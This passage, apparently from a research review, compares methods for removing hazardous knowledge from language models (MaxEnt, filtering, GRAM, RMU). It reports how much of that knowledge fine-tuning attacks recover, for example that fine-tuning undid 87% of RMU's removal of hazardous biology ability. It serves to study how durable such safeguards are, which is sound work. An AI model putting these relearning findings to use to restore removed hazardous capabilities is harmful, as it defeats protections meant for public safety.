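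Their smaller experiment with children's stories shows how large the difference can be. They fine-tuned for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic, at most about 33,000 tokens per topic. The table gives compute ratios on the removed topics, where 1 means the model predicts them as well as the ordinary baseline does.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |
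| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate fine-tuned copies of a filtered model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The filtered models improved by 0.09 even though they had never seen the removed topics, so an improvement of this size is not evidence of hidden knowledge. GRAM also improved by 0.09. MaxEnt improved by 0.14 and closed almost 90% of its gap to the baseline, which is much harder to explain unless some knowledge remained in the weights.

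LoRA adapters ended with the lowest ratio of the methods in the table, but their model was also worse on ordinary stories. The result still suggests that GRAM's modules have no special ability to prevent relearning. Resistance to relearning probably depends more on how little the rest of the model learned from the restricted text.

Roland and colleagues' results support this. They trained versions of GRAM that varied in how often restricted stories updated the core. After fine-tuning, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.78 when restricted stories never updated the core. It was 0.97 when they always did, about as high as with MaxEnt. A separate module is not enough for durable removal unless the developer also limits what the core learns.

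In another series of experiments, GRAM and filtering became more resistant to relearning as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This is partly because Roland and colleagues kept the fine-tuning budget at about 0.5 million tokens per subject while the training data grew with the model. The budget was roughly 22% of the training text on each subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker who scaled up the fine-tuning along with the model would presumably recover more.

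Differences in the retraining data also make it hard to rank SGTM, GRAM and REX. SGTM was retrained on almost 200 times as much text about the removed subject as GRAM's main models were. REX was retrained on more text than either, but hardly any of it was relevant. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how GRAM would respond to instruction tuning, the kind of training that Jin and colleagues used on REX. GRAM should be less vulnerable to retraining on unrelated data if its core never learned much about the restricted subjects, but this is only a prediction.

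### Does the architecture itself matter?

These experiments compare methods, so they can't show whether a mixture-of-experts model relearns faster than a dense one. Jin and colleagues applied dense-model methods only to mixture-of-experts models, while Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues trained only dense models. Zhuang and colleagues applied unlearning to both kinds, but they didn't use matched models or fine-tune them afterwards.

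In theory, the router could make relearning either easier or harder. If unlearning mainly rerouted the hazardous text, a small change to the router might send that text back to experts that still encode the knowledge. But each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. In Qwen3.5, a routed expert processes about 3% of tokens on average, and an expert used mainly for virology would receive even fewer from unrelated data, so damage from unlearning might last longer.

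The RMU results suggest that this second effect offers little protection. On Qwen3.5, fine-tuning on data chosen to exclude the life sciences undid 87% of RMU's reduction in hazardous biology performance within about 500 steps.
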